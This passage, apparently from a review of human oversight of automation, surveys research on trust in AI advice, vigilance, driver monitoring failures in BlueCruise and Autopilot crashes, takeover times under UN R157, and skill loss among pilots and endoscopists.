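So feedback works, but only if people find out that the model was wrong, and outside an experiment they often don't. They also need some knowledge of their own to fall back on. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) found a similar pattern with reasoning puzzles, where people adopted the AI's answer 81.8% of the time when least confident in their own and 35.9% when most confident. Relying on the AI when unsure is sensible if people judge their own ability well, but many don't. *Beyond the Steeper Curve* (2026) cites a study of 249 people in which those who overestimated their competence tended to reject advice they should have taken.

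Raising the stakes may not do much to match people's trust in AI advice to its reliability. In an experiment reported in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026), access to AI advice lowered accuracy by about 18 percentage points and raised confidence by 46 points on a 100-point scale. When participants had something at stake, their confidence rose by about ten points less, but their accuracy fell by almost as much. This combination is particularly dangerous because confident people are less likely to ask a colleague.

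General warnings also seem weak. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (2026) describes a study in which warning people about AI as a source lowered their trust in it but did not reduce the influence of particular false claims on their reasoning. Measuring only trust would have made the warning look effective.

A more promising idea is to teach people where a model fails. In *Teaching People LLM's Errors and Getting it Right*, Stringham, Hashemi Chaleshtori and colleagues (2025) investigated why earlier attempts had disappointing results. In their user study, teaching failure patterns improved results on a measure they proposed, but not the accuracy of people and model together. They think the approach could still work with better automatic ways to find failures. Employers would also have to repeat the lessons whenever they changed models, since people who had learned the old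 model's errors could distrust answers that are now right.

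## Keeping a human supervisor attentive

A supervisor who knows exactly how far to trust a machine may still miss its failure because she has stopped watching it. The classic evidence comes from Norman Mackworth, a British psychologist who studied lapses in attention among radar operators for the Royal Air Force in the 1940s. His volunteers watched a pointer that moved one step around a blank dial each second, and they pressed a key on the rare occasions when it moved two steps at once. They missed about 15% of these double steps in the first half hour and more than a quarter in each half hour after that.

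Psychologists disagree about why supervisors' attention lapses. If monotony makes supervisors drowsy, they need more to do. Warm, Parasuraman and Matthews argued in *Vigilance Requires Hard Mental Work and Is Stressful* (2008) that watching is itself tiring, because people must keep deciding whether anything has happened. If so, supervisors need shorter spells of watching and more rest.

Rare failures are harder to spot, even for a supervisor who has just started watching. *Rare Items Often Missed in Visual Searches* (Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner, 2005) describes an experiment in which people searched for tools in cluttered images. They missed 7% of the tools when half of the images contained one, but 30% when only 1% of the images did, partly because they gave up searching sooner. A supervisor therefore tends to miss a larger share of a machine's failures as the machine becomes more reliable.

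Drivers can also decide to do something other than supervise. The US National Transportation Safety Board's *Fatal Crashes Between Vehicles Operating in Hands-Free Partial Automation Mode* (2026) distinguishes mind-wandering, which people don't intend, from deliberate misuse, such as texting. A rest break may help with mind-wandering but won't stop someone who wants to watch a film. Designers can check that people are paying attention, limit how much they have to supervise, or give them something to do.

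### How a driver monitoring system works

Many cars with partial driving automation infer whether the driver is paying attention from torque, the twisting force on the steering wheel. This is a poor measure because a hand resting on the wheel may not register, while a knee pushing it will. A Tesla had been steering itself for 37 minutes before a fatal crash in Williston, Florida, and its sensor had detected torque from the driver for 25 seconds of that time.

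A camera gives more direct evidence. BlueCruise, Ford's partial automation system, allows hands-free driving on mapped motorways and tracks the driver's head and eyes with a camera on the steering column. In the 2022 Mustang Mach-E, the software assigned each look to a zone, such as the windscreen, the central screen, a side window or the footwell, and counted only looks at the windscreen as attentive.

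A timer started when the driver looked away. After five seconds, the car displayed a warning and sounded a chime. If the driver was already looking at the instrument panel, where the warning appeared, the chime came three seconds later. A driver who still didn't look up got a continuous sound and a vibration, and then the car braked to about 6 mph, or to a stop if it couldn't detect the lane lines. Looking at the windscreen for at least 0.2 seconds normally reset the timer.

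Some systems add a lockout, which stops the driver from using the automation again for a set time or for the rest of the trip. A lockout works as a penalty as well as a safeguard, because owners find reminders only mildly annoying but strongly dislike losing the automation.

### Two crashes with the monitor running

On the night of 24 February 2024, a Mach-E in San Antonio was travelling at about 75 mph with BlueCruise engaged while its driver followed directions to a charging station. The car ahead swerved out of the lane to avoid a stationary Honda, but the Mach-E hit it without braking and killed the Honda's driver.

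In the last five seconds, the Ford driver looked at the central screen three times, for 1.4, 1.6 and 1.0 seconds. After each look he glanced at the road, for 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2 seconds, or one second in total. The car covered about 53 metres during his longest look at the screen. No look at the screen exceeded the two-second maximum that US guidelines recommend. Each glance at the road reset the monitor's timer, and the monitor classified him as attentive, with medium to high confidence.

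The NTSB compares Ford's design with the requirements of Euro NCAP, a European programme that rates the safety of new cars.

| | BlueCruise in the crashed cars | Euro NCAP, for top ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Continuous look away before a warning | 5 s | 3 s |
| Repeated short looks away | Not counted | Detected at 10 s in total within 30 s |
| Look at the road that resets the count | 0.2 s | 2 s, for repeated short looks |
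| Phone held at the top of the wheel | Read as looking at the road | Must be detected |

The NTSB estimates that the Ford driver looked away for 14 to 20 of the last 30 seconds, well over Euro NCAP's limit. But another warning might not have saved the man in the Honda. The Ford driver had already received warnings 29 and 8 seconds before the crash, and he was looking at the screen again within three seconds of the later one. A monitor that kept track of recent warnings could slow the car sooner when a driver keeps returning to the same distraction.

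The Philadelphia crash, on 3 March 2024, exposed a different weakness. A Mach-E using BlueCruise drove at 72 mph through a 45 mph work zone and hit two stationary cars, killing their drivers. The Mach-E's driver was impaired by alcohol and was probably using her phone. The monitor recorded her as looking towards the windscreen throughout the last five seconds, but the only photograph it took showed her holding a rectangular object at the top of the steering wheel.

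Investigators seated another driver in the same position in a similar car and had him look at a phone held there, upright and then sideways. The monitor consistently classified him as looking at the windscreen. The camera on the steering column captured his face but nothing between the top of the wheel and the glass. The test shows that the woman could have been reading her phone without getting a warning, though it doesn't prove that she was. Ford also had not designed the monitor to detect drowsiness or impairment.

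The NTSB recommended that Ford's monitors warn drivers when short glances away add up, tell a driver watching the road from one looking at a phone held in front of it, and time their warnings to keep drivers' eyes on the road. It asked the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US car safety regulator, to require similar monitors in all new cars with partial automation. It also recommended that BlueCruise operate only with automatic emergency braking switched on and with tighter limits on speeding, and that the Department of Transportation write guidelines that promote "driver engagement by design". The European Union has required distraction warnings in all new cars since July 2026.

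Ford's replies to investigators mostly concerned the sensors. Above 65 mph, the Mach-E's cruise control is designed not to slow for vehicles that its sensors have never detected moving, because the system might mistake a sign or bridge for a car and brake unnecessarily. Ford also said that it did not expect current emergency braking systems to identify a stationary car with high confidence at high speed and at night, and that its approach to false alarms was consistent with the rest of the industry. This may be a fair account of the sensors, but their limits make the driver's attention more important. The owner's manual doesn't mention the 65 mph restriction, so drivers had little reason to know how much depended on their attention.

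Even a perfect gaze tracker can't detect that a driver who is looking at a hazard won't act on it. In *Automation Expectation Mismatch* (Victor, Tivesten and colleagues, 2018), drivers supervised a highly reliable car on a test track for 30 minutes, after which the vehicle ahead moved aside to reveal a stationary car or a garbage bag. Reminders kept drivers' eyes on the road and hands on the wheel, but 21 of 76 drivers still hit the object while looking at it. Some had apparently expected the car to avoid it, and a reminder only to watch the road doesn't correct that expectation.

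### What drivers learn in a month

The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a US research body funded by insurers, and MIT's AgeLab have studied how people's behaviour changes as they get used to partial automation. In *Rinse and repeat*, Reagan, Cicchino and colleagues (2024) lent 29 people in the Boston area a Volvo S90 for four weeks each. The car had Pilot Assist, which required drivers to keep their hands on the wheel. Volvo updated the system twice during the project, so the researchers divided the drivers into groups. The table shows the percentage of motorway driving time that drivers spent using a phone or the car's controls, eating, grooming or doing something similar.

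| Group | By hand, weeks 1–2 | Pilot Assist, weeks 1–2 | By hand, weeks 3–4 | Pilot Assist, weeks 3–4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, before both updates (10 people) | 12.1% | 5.7% | 16.8% | 18.8% |
| B, between the updates (10) | 12.8% | 7.4% | 9.6% | 24.7% |
| C, after both updates (9) | 15.2% | 31.8% | 18.7% | 33.7% |

Groups A and B were cautious with Pilot Assist at first but became more than three times as distracted, while group C was highly distracted from the start. This fits the idea that people relax once they trust a machine, but the evidence for groups A and B is limited. In the second half of the month, group B used Pilot Assist for only about 36 minutes of the analysed driving, and group A for about an hour. Group A's overall difference in distraction between Pilot Assist and manual driving in those weeks could be due to chance, though its members were significantly more likely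 to handle their phones with Pilot Assist on.

IIHS's *Drivers quickly learn to skirt limits set by partial automation systems* (2024) reports that all three groups were distracted more often with Pilot Assist than without it. When the table is weighted by hours driven, this is true of the whole month only for group C. Group A was distracted about 11% of the time with Pilot Assist and 14% without it, group B 11% and 12%, and group C 32% and 17%. It is true of all three groups only in the second half of the month.

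Discouragingly, Group C was the most distracted even though it had the most insistent hands-on-wheel warnings. But its members also did more motorway driving, and their training emphasised the benefits of automation, whereas the earlier groups' training had emphasised its limits. It is impossible to tell which of these differences mattered. Drivers also chose when to switch Pilot Assist on, and perhaps they preferred easy stretches of road where they would have been distracted anyway.

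The other study looked at how people respond to the warnings. Mueller, Gershon and colleagues (2024), in *Finding windows of opportunity*, gave 14 people who had never used partial automation a 2020 Tesla Model 3 for a month. Its Autopilot monitored them only by measuring the torque they applied to the steering wheel. If it detected too little, it showed a silent message with a flashing blue light, then added beeps, and finally slowed the car and locked the driver out of Autopilot for the rest of the trip.

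The drivers covered 12,161 miles with Autopilot on and triggered 3,858 warnings, about one every three miles. Between the first and fourth weeks, the rate of initial warnings rose by 26%, while the rate of escalated warnings fell by 64%. The drivers had learned how long they could ignore a warning before it escalated. Around the initial warnings, they spent more time with both hands off the wheel (up 33 percentage points), looking away from the road (up 9 points) and doing things unrelated to driving (up 9 points). They also took their hands off the wheel again about a second sooner after a warning ended.

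The escalation did work in one respect, since drivers let fewer warnings continue. There were 16 lockouts in the month, nine in the first week and one in the last. One driver accounted for 12 of them, which suggests a few people need much firmer limits than everyone else. Mueller and colleagues propose adapting the warnings to each driver's record, so that someone who repeatedly ignores them gets less time before the next stage.

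When the driver's hands were visible, 52% of the initial warnings came while at least one hand was already on the wheel. These nuisance alarms taught people to jiggle the wheel, which they can do without watching traffic. The message appeared on the central screen, and during an initial warning, the share of time people spent looking at the road fell from 77% to 56%, while the share spent looking at the screen rose from 12% to 32%. A reminder to pay attention should at least appear where the driver needs to look.

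The study examined only the periods around warnings, and the video was too poor to code drivers' gaze for about a third of the initial warnings. The study can't show how attentive the drivers were over whole trips, or whether frequent short lapses are safer than occasional long ones.

### What a good safeguard includes

IIHS's *First partial driving automation safeguard ratings show industry has work to do* (March 2024) graded the safeguards of 14 systems as good, acceptable, marginal or poor. None was rated good, Lexus's Teammate was acceptable, one system each from GM and Nissan was marginal, and the other 11 were poor.

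| Area | Main requirements | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Monitoring | Detect when eyes leave the road or hands aren't ready to steer, and when something covers the camera | No system met them all |
| Reminders | Two kinds of alert within 10 s, then a third kind or a slowdown before 20 s | Four systems met them all |
| Emergency | Slow down within 35 s, call for help, and lock the driver out for the rest of the drive | Only GM's Super Cruise met them all |
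| Involvement | Driver starts or confirms lane changes, and can steer within the lane without switching the automation off | More systems did well here than in any other area |
| Other safety features | No automation without seat belts, automatic emergency braking and lane departure prevention | Three systems met them all |

The requirements are more useful to a designer than the grades. Every area had at least one system that did well, so manufacturers already know how to build most of these safeguards. The requirements for other safety features are especially sensible, because emergency braking helps most when a driver has lost concentration.

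Passing the reminder test does not guarantee attention, though. PropertyCasualty360's *Most partially automated vehicles lack proper safeguards, IIHS reports* (2024) lists BlueCruise among the poor systems, but BlueCruise met every requirement for reminders and came very close to meeting those for monitoring. In the reminder test, a person deliberately keeps looking away. The San Antonio driver kept glancing back, so a system could pass the test and still not warn him.

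The grades apply only to the models and software that IIHS tested. IIHS expected manufacturers to improve their systems quickly, and Tesla's two systems were running software that predated a recall in December 2023. Buyers also can't use the institute's main award to judge these safeguards. IIHS's *Two additional models garner Top Safety Pick+ awards* (2026) lists the current criteria, which cover crash tests, headlights and crash prevention but not partial automation. The 2026–27 Tesla Model Y won the award in September 2026, but the award doesn't measure how well the car monitors its driver.

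### How many machines one person can supervise

Employers can prevent some lapses in attention by giving each person a manageable amount to watch. For example, EU rules normally limit airport screeners to 20 minutes of continuous X-ray viewing, followed by at least 10 minutes away from the images.

For people who supervise several machines, researchers have a formula for the maximum number, or *fan-out*. Dan Olsen and Michael Goodrich proposed the basic version for robots in 2003, and Cummings and Mitchell later added waiting time:

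number of machines = neglect time / (interaction time + waiting time) + 1

Neglect time is how long a machine can work acceptably without a person's attention. Interaction time is how long the person needs to get it working acceptably again. Waiting time is the time between the machine needing help and getting it.

Suppose a woman supervises delivery robots that can each travel for 50 seconds before needing 10 seconds of help. If she always responds at once, she can help five others while the first is travelling, so she can supervise 50 / 10 + 1 = 6 robots. If each robot also waits 10 seconds for her to notice it and work out what is wrong, she can supervise only 50 / 20 + 1 = 3.5, or three in practice.

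Even the result of six assumes that she never rests, because helping six robots for 10 seconds each fills the whole 60-second cycle. Real requests also arrive in bunches. If two robots get stuck at the same kerb, one has to wait, which may be dangerous if it is standing in a cycle lane. A safe number must therefore be lower than the formula's maximum.

Waiting time is also hard to include in the formula because it depends on the number of robots, which is what the formula is meant to calculate. The more robots a supervisor has, the longer each one waits. When one robot waits because she is helping another, the formula counts those seconds twice, once as waiting and once as the other robot's interaction time. The formula works better for the time she spends reorienting herself. To account for queues, an employer needs a simulation or a trial with real supervisors.

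As robots improve, the formula can dangerously overestimate how many a supervisor can handle. If each robot travels for 590 seconds before needing 10 seconds of help, the basic formula allows 60 robots. But she can't follow 60 robots, and each request will come from one she hasn't thought about for ten minutes. If she needs 30 seconds to understand its situation, the number falls to 590 / 40 + 1, or about 16. The formula also assumes that she learns when a robot needs her. If one drives down the wrong street without asking for help, she will find it only by checking robots that seem fine, which also takes time.

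Giving each person very few robots to supervise isn't necessarily safe either. One person watching one dependable robot has almost the same job as Mackworth's volunteers. She might do better with two or three robots, or with some other work that she can drop immediately.

### Giving the supervisor something to do

The obvious way to keep a driver active is to leave her part of the steering. Carmakers can let her adjust the car's position with little force and without switching off the automation. The NTSB cites work by Fuchs, Sakai and Tamura (2024) in which shared steering kept the car less well centred but improved drivers' engagement. The imprecision seems to help because drivers can feel that their steering is needed. This benefit is limited to systems that require hands on the wheel.

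People who are allowed to steer may not do so. BlueCruise permitted small corrections, but the San Antonio driver wasn't touching the wheel, and the Philadelphia driver seemed to be resting her forearms on it. Volvo's updates also allowed more manual steering before the automation became inactive, and the drivers who had both updates were the most distracted group in the study. The groups differed in other ways, so this is weak evidence against shared steering, but it does suggest that designers must require some activity rather than merely permit it. A scheduled return to manual work does require activity, and it helped people detect failures in the flight simulation described earlier.

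Airport security software inserts pictures of guns, knives and bombs into the X-ray images of real bags, and the screener learns straight away whether she caught or missed one. This method, called threat image projection, makes targets less rare, gives screeners feedback they almost never get from real bags, and shows managers who needs more training.

The experimental support is good, but the experiments used a stronger treatment than the occasional planted gun. Wolfe and colleagues found in 2007 that most attempts to make people better at finding rare targets failed. The exception was a short burst of practice with frequent targets and full feedback, after which people kept detecting more of the rare ones. Wolfe, Brunelli and colleagues tested such a burst with 125 new US airport screeners (*Prevalence Effects in Newly Trained Airport Checkpoint Screeners*, 2013). They searched simulated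 bags in five blocks. Threats appeared in at most 5% of bags, except in the fourth block, where they appeared in half and the screeners got feedback. The screeners did better in the last block than in the first three, although threats were rare again.

Some of that gain could come from practice, because the improved block always came last, and the study doesn't show how long the gain lasted. The screeners also became more willing to call a bag suspicious, so an airport that uses the method should expect more needless searches. Those extra searches are probably acceptable when looking for bombs, but extra false alarms are less clearly acceptable for a supervisor if each one stops a production line.

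Planted targets have practical risks too. If the fakes look slightly different from real threats, people may become good at spotting only the fakes. Software must also reveal each fake before anyone acts on it, or a planted image of a gun could close a terminal. A remote supervisor who works entirely from a screen could practise the same way, as long as planted faults never hide real ones. A driver on a public road can't safely do so, because a false image of a stopped car could make her swerve into another car.

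## Returning control to a person in time

Even an attentive supervisor needs time to act, and someone who has been doing other things needs more. Cars with conditional automation (SAE Level 3) let the driver read or watch a film until the car signals for a takeover, the transfer of control from machine to person. The designer has to decide how early the car should signal and what it should do if the driver doesn't respond.

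### What happens during a takeover

Suppose a woman is answering emails on her phone while her car drives itself along a motorway, and her lane is about to close for roadworks. The car must detect that it can't deal with the closure, then warn her. She looks up, works out that the lane is ending and that a lorry is beside her, puts down the phone, takes the wheel and brakes. She may steer too much or too little for a while, so the takeover isn't complete until she is holding her lane and speed steadily.

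If any step fails, the whole handover can fail. If the car doesn't detect the closure, it gives no warning, and the driver will act only if she happens to look up. If the warning is a silent message on the dashboard, she may miss it. She may also see the roadworks but not the lorry.

Researchers usually time only part of this process. *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019) measures from the warning, or from the start of the hazard if there is no warning, until the driver brakes, steers or presses a button. This response is easy to record, but its timing is a poor measure of readiness. A driver who grabs the wheel after one second without noticing the lorry scores better than one who checks the mirror and steers after three. An earlier review that Zhang and colleagues summarise found that drivers with more time took over later but did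 it better.

Driving can stay unsteady long after a person retakes the controls. In a simulator study, *Transition to manual* (2014), Merat and colleagues found that drivers took about 35 to 40 seconds to stabilise their position in the lane. At motorway speed, a car covers more than a kilometre in that time. Pipkorn, Dozza and Tivesten (2022) studied takeovers on public roads, using a car that seemed automated but had a hidden driver. When prompted to take over, participants looked down at the instrument panel and took about 15 seconds to return to watching the road ahead as much as in ordinary driving.

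### How long drivers take

The meta-analysis by Zhang and colleagues covers 129 studies with 4,556 participants and 520 average takeover times, one for each group or condition. These averages had a mean of 2.72 seconds, a standard deviation of 1.45 seconds and a range of 0.69 to 19.79 seconds.

Zhang and colleagues also compared conditions within the same experiment, which gives better evidence of cause and effect.

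| Change in conditions | Effect on average takeover time | Studies |
|---|---|---|
| More time available | +1.35 s | Six or more |
| Holding a device such as a phone | +1.33 s | Six or more |
| Doing a hands-free visual task | +0.29 s | Six or more |
| Getting a request instead of having to notice the hazard | −0.58 s | Six or more |
| Taking over for the second time | −1.00 s | Six or more |
| Having had eyes closed | +1.19 s | Five or fewer |
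| Sound or vibration instead of a visual warning alone | −1.41 s | Five or fewer |

The first row shows that people take longer when the situation is less urgent. Across all the studies, takeovers averaged 2.25 seconds in urgent situations and 3.95 seconds when there was little urgency. In one experiment, drivers who saw a 60-second countdown took 19.8 seconds on average, presumably because they saw no reason to hurry. Takeover time therefore depends on how quickly people choose to respond as well as how quickly they can, and a slow response to an early request may be safe.

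The averages also don't show how long the slowest people take. Martens and Zhang (2020), in *Transition from automated to manual driving*, note that individual times could be much longer than the means, and that collisions are outliers in the distribution. The standard deviation of 1.45 seconds measures variation between the averages, not between individual drivers. In the studies that reported both average response times and the variation between drivers, conditions with slower averages also tended to have more variation (r = 0.82). Anything that delays the average driver, such as holding a phone, may therefore delay the slowest drivers even more.

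Eriksson and Stanton (2017) studied non-emergency takeovers in *Take-over time in highly automated vehicles*. In a simulator, 26 people drove at 70 mph, with and without another task. They needed between 1.9 and 25.7 seconds to take control, as Eureka's *takeover time in driverless cars crucial to safety* reports. Their responses were slower and more variable when they had another task. According to The Engineer's *UK team flags importance of transition time for driverless cars*, the takeover requests came only 30 to 45 seconds apart, so the drivers had little time to forget about the road. Stanton wanted designers to accommodate the full range of times instead of the mean or median.

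Nearly all this evidence comes from simulators; only five of the 129 studies in the meta-analysis used a real car. Average takeover times did not differ significantly with the realism of the simulator, which is somewhat reassuring, but volunteers in any simulator expect something to happen soon. Since people responded a full second faster in their second takeover than in their first, a study that averages over several takeovers probably underestimates how long an owner will need the first time the car hands back control.

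Practising takeovers is worthwhile for the same reason, although the one-second gain was measured within a single experiment and may not last until the driver next has to take over. Practice with planted failures helped the students running the simulated life-support system, and it could also prepare drivers to take over when the car gives no warning.

### Why the average is too short

A car's stopping distance is its speed multiplied by the response time, plus the braking distance, which is the speed squared divided by twice the deceleration. At 33 metres per second (about 74 mph), with hard braking at 7 metres per second squared, the braking distance is 33² / 14, or about 78 metres.

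| Time before the driver brakes | Distance before braking | Total distance to stop |
|---|---|---|
| 2.7 s | 89 m | 167 m |
| 8 s | 264 m | 342 m |
| 25.7 s | 848 m | 926 m |

Suppose the car's sensors detect a stationary vehicle 150 metres ahead. That is the minimum forward range that the amended version of UNECE's *UN Regulation No. 157*, an international rule for automated lane keeping, requires for cars approved to drive themselves at 130 km/h. If the car only warned the driver, one who braked after 2.7 seconds would still hit the vehicle at about 34 mph, and one who needed 8 seconds would hit it before braking at all. Even a 250-metre range would leave the driver only 5.2 seconds to look up, understand the situation and start braking.

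A design that allowed only the average response time would also fail often. Suppose individual times average 2.7 seconds with a standard deviation of 1.5 seconds and follow a log-normal curve, which has a long tail of slow responses. This shape fitted the averages in the meta-analysis better than a symmetrical bell curve. About 40% of responses would be slower than average, nearly one in 100 would take more than 8 seconds, and one in 1,000 would take almost 12 seconds or longer. In a fleet with a million takeovers a year, allowing 2.7 seconds would give drivers too little time about 400,000 times. Allowing 8 seconds would cut this to about 9,300.

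A car that allows its driver to look away can't safely rely on them to avoid a sudden obstacle, so it has to brake or steer by itself. It should ask for a takeover only when it can keep driving safely while the person gets ready, for example when a map shows that the motorway ends in two kilometres. It should then ask as early as possible. People will probably take longer to respond when they have more warning, but they can use the extra time to check the traffic.

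### When nobody responds

The driver may be asleep or ill, so the car also needs a way to finish the journey safely on its own. *UN Regulation No 157* (2021), from the UN Economic Commission for Europe (UNECE), sets out such a fallback for cars that drive themselves on motorway-type roads. The car first issues a *transition demand*, a request for the driver to take over, and must make the warning stronger within four seconds. If the driver still hasn't taken over, the car begins a *minimal risk manoeuvre* no sooner than 10 seconds after the demand, though after a severe failure it may begin immediately. The car switches on its hazard lights and slows to a stop, normally braking at no more than 4 metres per second squared. The driver can take over at any time during the manoeuvre.

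If the car can predict where it will have to stop driving itself, it must issue a takeover request early enough to brake to a stop before that point if the driver doesn't respond. At 33 metres per second, it would travel 330 metres during the 10 seconds allowed for a response and another 136 metres while braking, so it would have to issue the request at least 466 metres ahead. This distance is a better basis for a design than any average response time, because it allows for a driver who never responds.

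Ten seconds is also about as long as some researchers recommend. Zhang and colleagues summarise one earlier review that concluded less than 7 seconds was too short for a fully distracted driver, and another that concluded 10 seconds was adequate. But a willing driver can take longer. The slowest driver in Eriksson and Stanton's study took so long that such a car would already have stopped, although the stronger warnings might have hurried her.

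To reduce delay, the regulation requires on-board displays that the driver was using for something else to switch off when the transition demand begins, as UNECE explains in an amendment. This would stop a film on the central screen but not a game on the driver's own phone, and handheld devices caused one of the largest delays in the meta-analysis. If the driver responds only by taking hold of the wheel, the car must confirm that she is attentive before it hands over control. This check depends on driver monitoring, which could still misclassify a driver looking at a phone as watching the road.

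Stopping is usually much safer than carrying on with nobody in control, but a stationary car in a live motorway lane is dangerous, as the San Antonio and Philadelphia crashes showed. It could become the kind of obstacle that another car's automation is designed to ignore at high speed. The danger is greatest at night, around a bend or in a tunnel, and the occupants may make it worse by getting out.

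The original regulation limited automated driving to 60 km/h, which mostly meant traffic jams. GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R157* (2022) describes the amendment that raised the limit to 130 km/h and added provisions on changing lanes and on minimal risk manoeuvres. A car that can change lanes may be able to reach the hard shoulder, but it must detect fast traffic coming up behind, and some roads have no hard shoulder.

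The best place to stop also depends on why the car is stopping. If the driver has fainted but the car is working normally, it could continue to a safer place. If it has lost the sensors on one side, changing lanes may be riskier than stopping where it is. Designers should test these cases separately. They should also test how the traffic behind reacts, since a manoeuvre that protects the car's occupants could still cause a crash behind it.

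### What airline pilots forget

An aircraft can't stop in the air and wait for help, so its pilots must still know how to fly it without the automation. For *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, Casner, Geven and colleagues (2014) tested 16 working Boeing 747-400 pilots in a full flight simulator. The pilots had flown almost 18,000 hours on average. Eleven said they at least sometimes switched off the autopilot to stay in practice, but only two also switched off the flight director, which shows pilots what control inputs to make. None practised navigating with radio beacons instead of the flight computer.

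The pilots' ability to read the instruments and handle the controls was mostly intact. They made some errors in speed and altitude when flying by hand, but turning off both the autopilot and the flight director didn't consistently make these errors worse. During a missed approach, in which the pilot abandons the landing and climbs away, they were more likely to deviate from their assigned speed with the flight director on than off.

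The pilots did much worse when they had to keep track of where they were and what came next. Without the flight computer, only one of the 16 completed the arrival, approach and missed approach without a significant navigation error. Seven misjudged the point at which to abandon the landing, and three descended below the minimum altitude. They could still operate the radio equipment, but most of the serious mistakes came from failing to check the chart and decide what to do next.

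The pilots also struggled with instrument failures when the experimenters secretly disabled the warnings that normally identify them. Like the drivers, they could notice a problem without getting it under control. When one altimeter gave false readings, every pilot remarked that something was wrong, but five did not check another altimeter and strayed from their assigned altitude. In another test, all the airspeed readings were wrong. Fifteen pilots triggered the warning that the aircraft was close to a stall, and eight of them triggered it at least four times.

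Pilots whose minds wandered more during the session made more navigation errors (r = 0.56) and triggered more stall warnings (r = 0.76). Casner and colleagues suggest that pilots may keep their mental skills if they follow the computer's work closely, and lose them if they let it run without following along. This is plausible, but the study did not test the same pilots earlier or compare them with pilots who had flown without automation. Some of the pilots tested may never have been good at diagnosing failures, or may have had trouble concentrating in the simulator. The copilot had also been told not to offer advice, so a normal crew might have caught more of the mistakes.

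A study published in 1971 supports the distinction between the two kinds of skill. Mengelkoch and colleagues trained people to fly by instruments and tested them again after four months without flying. Their control of the aircraft had lasted well, but their memory for procedures had deteriorated significantly. Practising landings by hand therefore won't necessarily keep up the skills that pilots are most likely to lose.

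### Colonoscopy after routine AI use

Doctors who search for growths in the bowel can use AI that marks suspicious areas on the screen. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied how doctors at four Polish centres performed without such a system after they had begun using it. The 19 doctors had each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies. Once the centres introduced the AI, the date of the examination determined whether it was on.

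The main measure was the share of examinations in which the doctor found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancer. In examinations done without AI, this share fell from 28.4% of 795 in the three months before the system arrived to 22.4% of 648 in the three months after the doctors had got used to it. The 95% confidence interval for the drop is 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points. The drop remained after the researchers adjusted for patients' age and sex.

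The study was observational, so other changes may also have affected its result. Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme on 1 January 2022, and the centres used the free capacity to take more patients from their waiting lists, doing 1,382 examinations in the second period compared with 795 in the first. Busier doctors may have looked less carefully, or the new patients may have had fewer adenomas. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review, adds seasonal variation and other trends over time as possible explanations. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI quoted in Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025), also cautioned against concluding that AI alone had caused a loss of skill.

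The examinations with AI give another reason for doubt. Doctors found adenomas in 25.3% of them, which is also below the 28.4% from before the AI was introduced, although this difference was not significant after adjustment. A change in patients or workload could have lowered both rates, but doctors may also have found fewer adenomas with AI because they relied on it and searched less carefully.

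*Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) found no significant loss of skill among 13 doctors in Norway. The doctors did 5,013 colonoscopies, first without AI, then with it, then without it again. The table shows how often they found a polyp of at least 5 mm.

| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
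| Experienced (6) | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Less experienced (7) | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

Pedersen and colleagues suggest that any loss of skill may be temporary. The Polish doctors were still using AI on other days, whereas the Norwegian doctors had stopped. The Polish study is therefore more relevant to a hospital whose AI fails for an afternoon, and the Norwegian study to one that stops using it. The experienced Norwegian doctors also found no more polyps with AI than without it, so perhaps they had never relied on it much. Their results are still compatible with a modest loss of skill, since the 95% confidence interval includes a fall of up to 24% in the odds of finding a polyp.

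### Do practice schedules work?

Aviation has long had rules about recent practice. Casner and colleagues note that US pilots may go almost two years without flying and still fly by sight without passengers, but only six months if they want to fly by instruments. These limits address the forgetting that comes from not flying, but an airline pilot can fly every week and still leave nearly all the navigation to the computer.

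In 2013, the FAA issued a safety alert encouraging airlines to promote manual flying when conditions are suitable, but it set no minimum number of hours. Three years later, the US Department of Transportation's inspector general reported that the FAA could not determine how often airline pilots flew by hand. Without that information, it's hard to tell whether the advice changed what pilots did, let alone whether it prevented accidents.

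In the study of airline pilots, those who said they had practised recognising puzzling instrument readings in their airline's regular training handled the failures no better than the others. Casner and colleagues suspect that such training covers a few familiar failures and doesn't prepare pilots for unexpected ones. They recommend more practice in navigation and diagnosis, perhaps on ordinary computers, which are cheaper than a full simulator.

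For medicine, van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) propose scheduled work or simulation with the AI switched off. In a letter about the Polish study, they argue that doctors may reasonably shift their attention to other tasks when AI takes one over, as long as hospitals preserve the skills doctors need when it fails. In their reply, Budzyń, Romańczyk and Mori describe their study as hypothesis-generating and call for trials to establish whether the loss of skill is real before anyone develops ways to prevent it.

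In the Polish study, the doctors worked without AI in 47% of the second period's examinations, far more than most practice schedules would require, and their detection rate still fell. If AI caused the fall, switching it off now and then may not be enough. Doctors might also need feedback on what they missed, which an unaided examination doesn't provide. A hospital could provide some by having them search recorded examinations without AI and then showing them the growths they overlooked.

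## Designing overrides and emergency stops

Pilots and drivers who have kept up their skills still need controls that let them use those skills. In an override, one party, human or machine, cancels or replaces the other's command. An override can be much smaller than a takeover. For example, a driver who nudges the wheel to give a lorry more room overrides the steering for two seconds and probably wants the automation to carry on afterwards.

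The designer has to decide who may override whom, what action triggers the override, how fast it takes effect, whether the machine may resume by itself, and what state the override leaves the machine in.

### Stopping a robot

If a crate-stacking robot arm catches a worker's sleeve in its gripper, any colleague who sees it happen should be able to stop the robot, even without training on it, because an unnecessary stop loses only a few minutes' work. Only someone who has checked that the worker is free should be able to restart it. The safety sensors should also be able to override an operator, so that pressing "run" doesn't start the robot when they detect a person inside its fence.

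Someone who needs to stop a robot arm in an emergency has no time to log in or search a menu, so a single movement has to stop it. The best movements are those people already make when frightened. Hand-held controls for programming robots often have a three-position switch, and the robot moves only while the programmer holds the switch halfway in. It stops if she lets go or clenches her hand.

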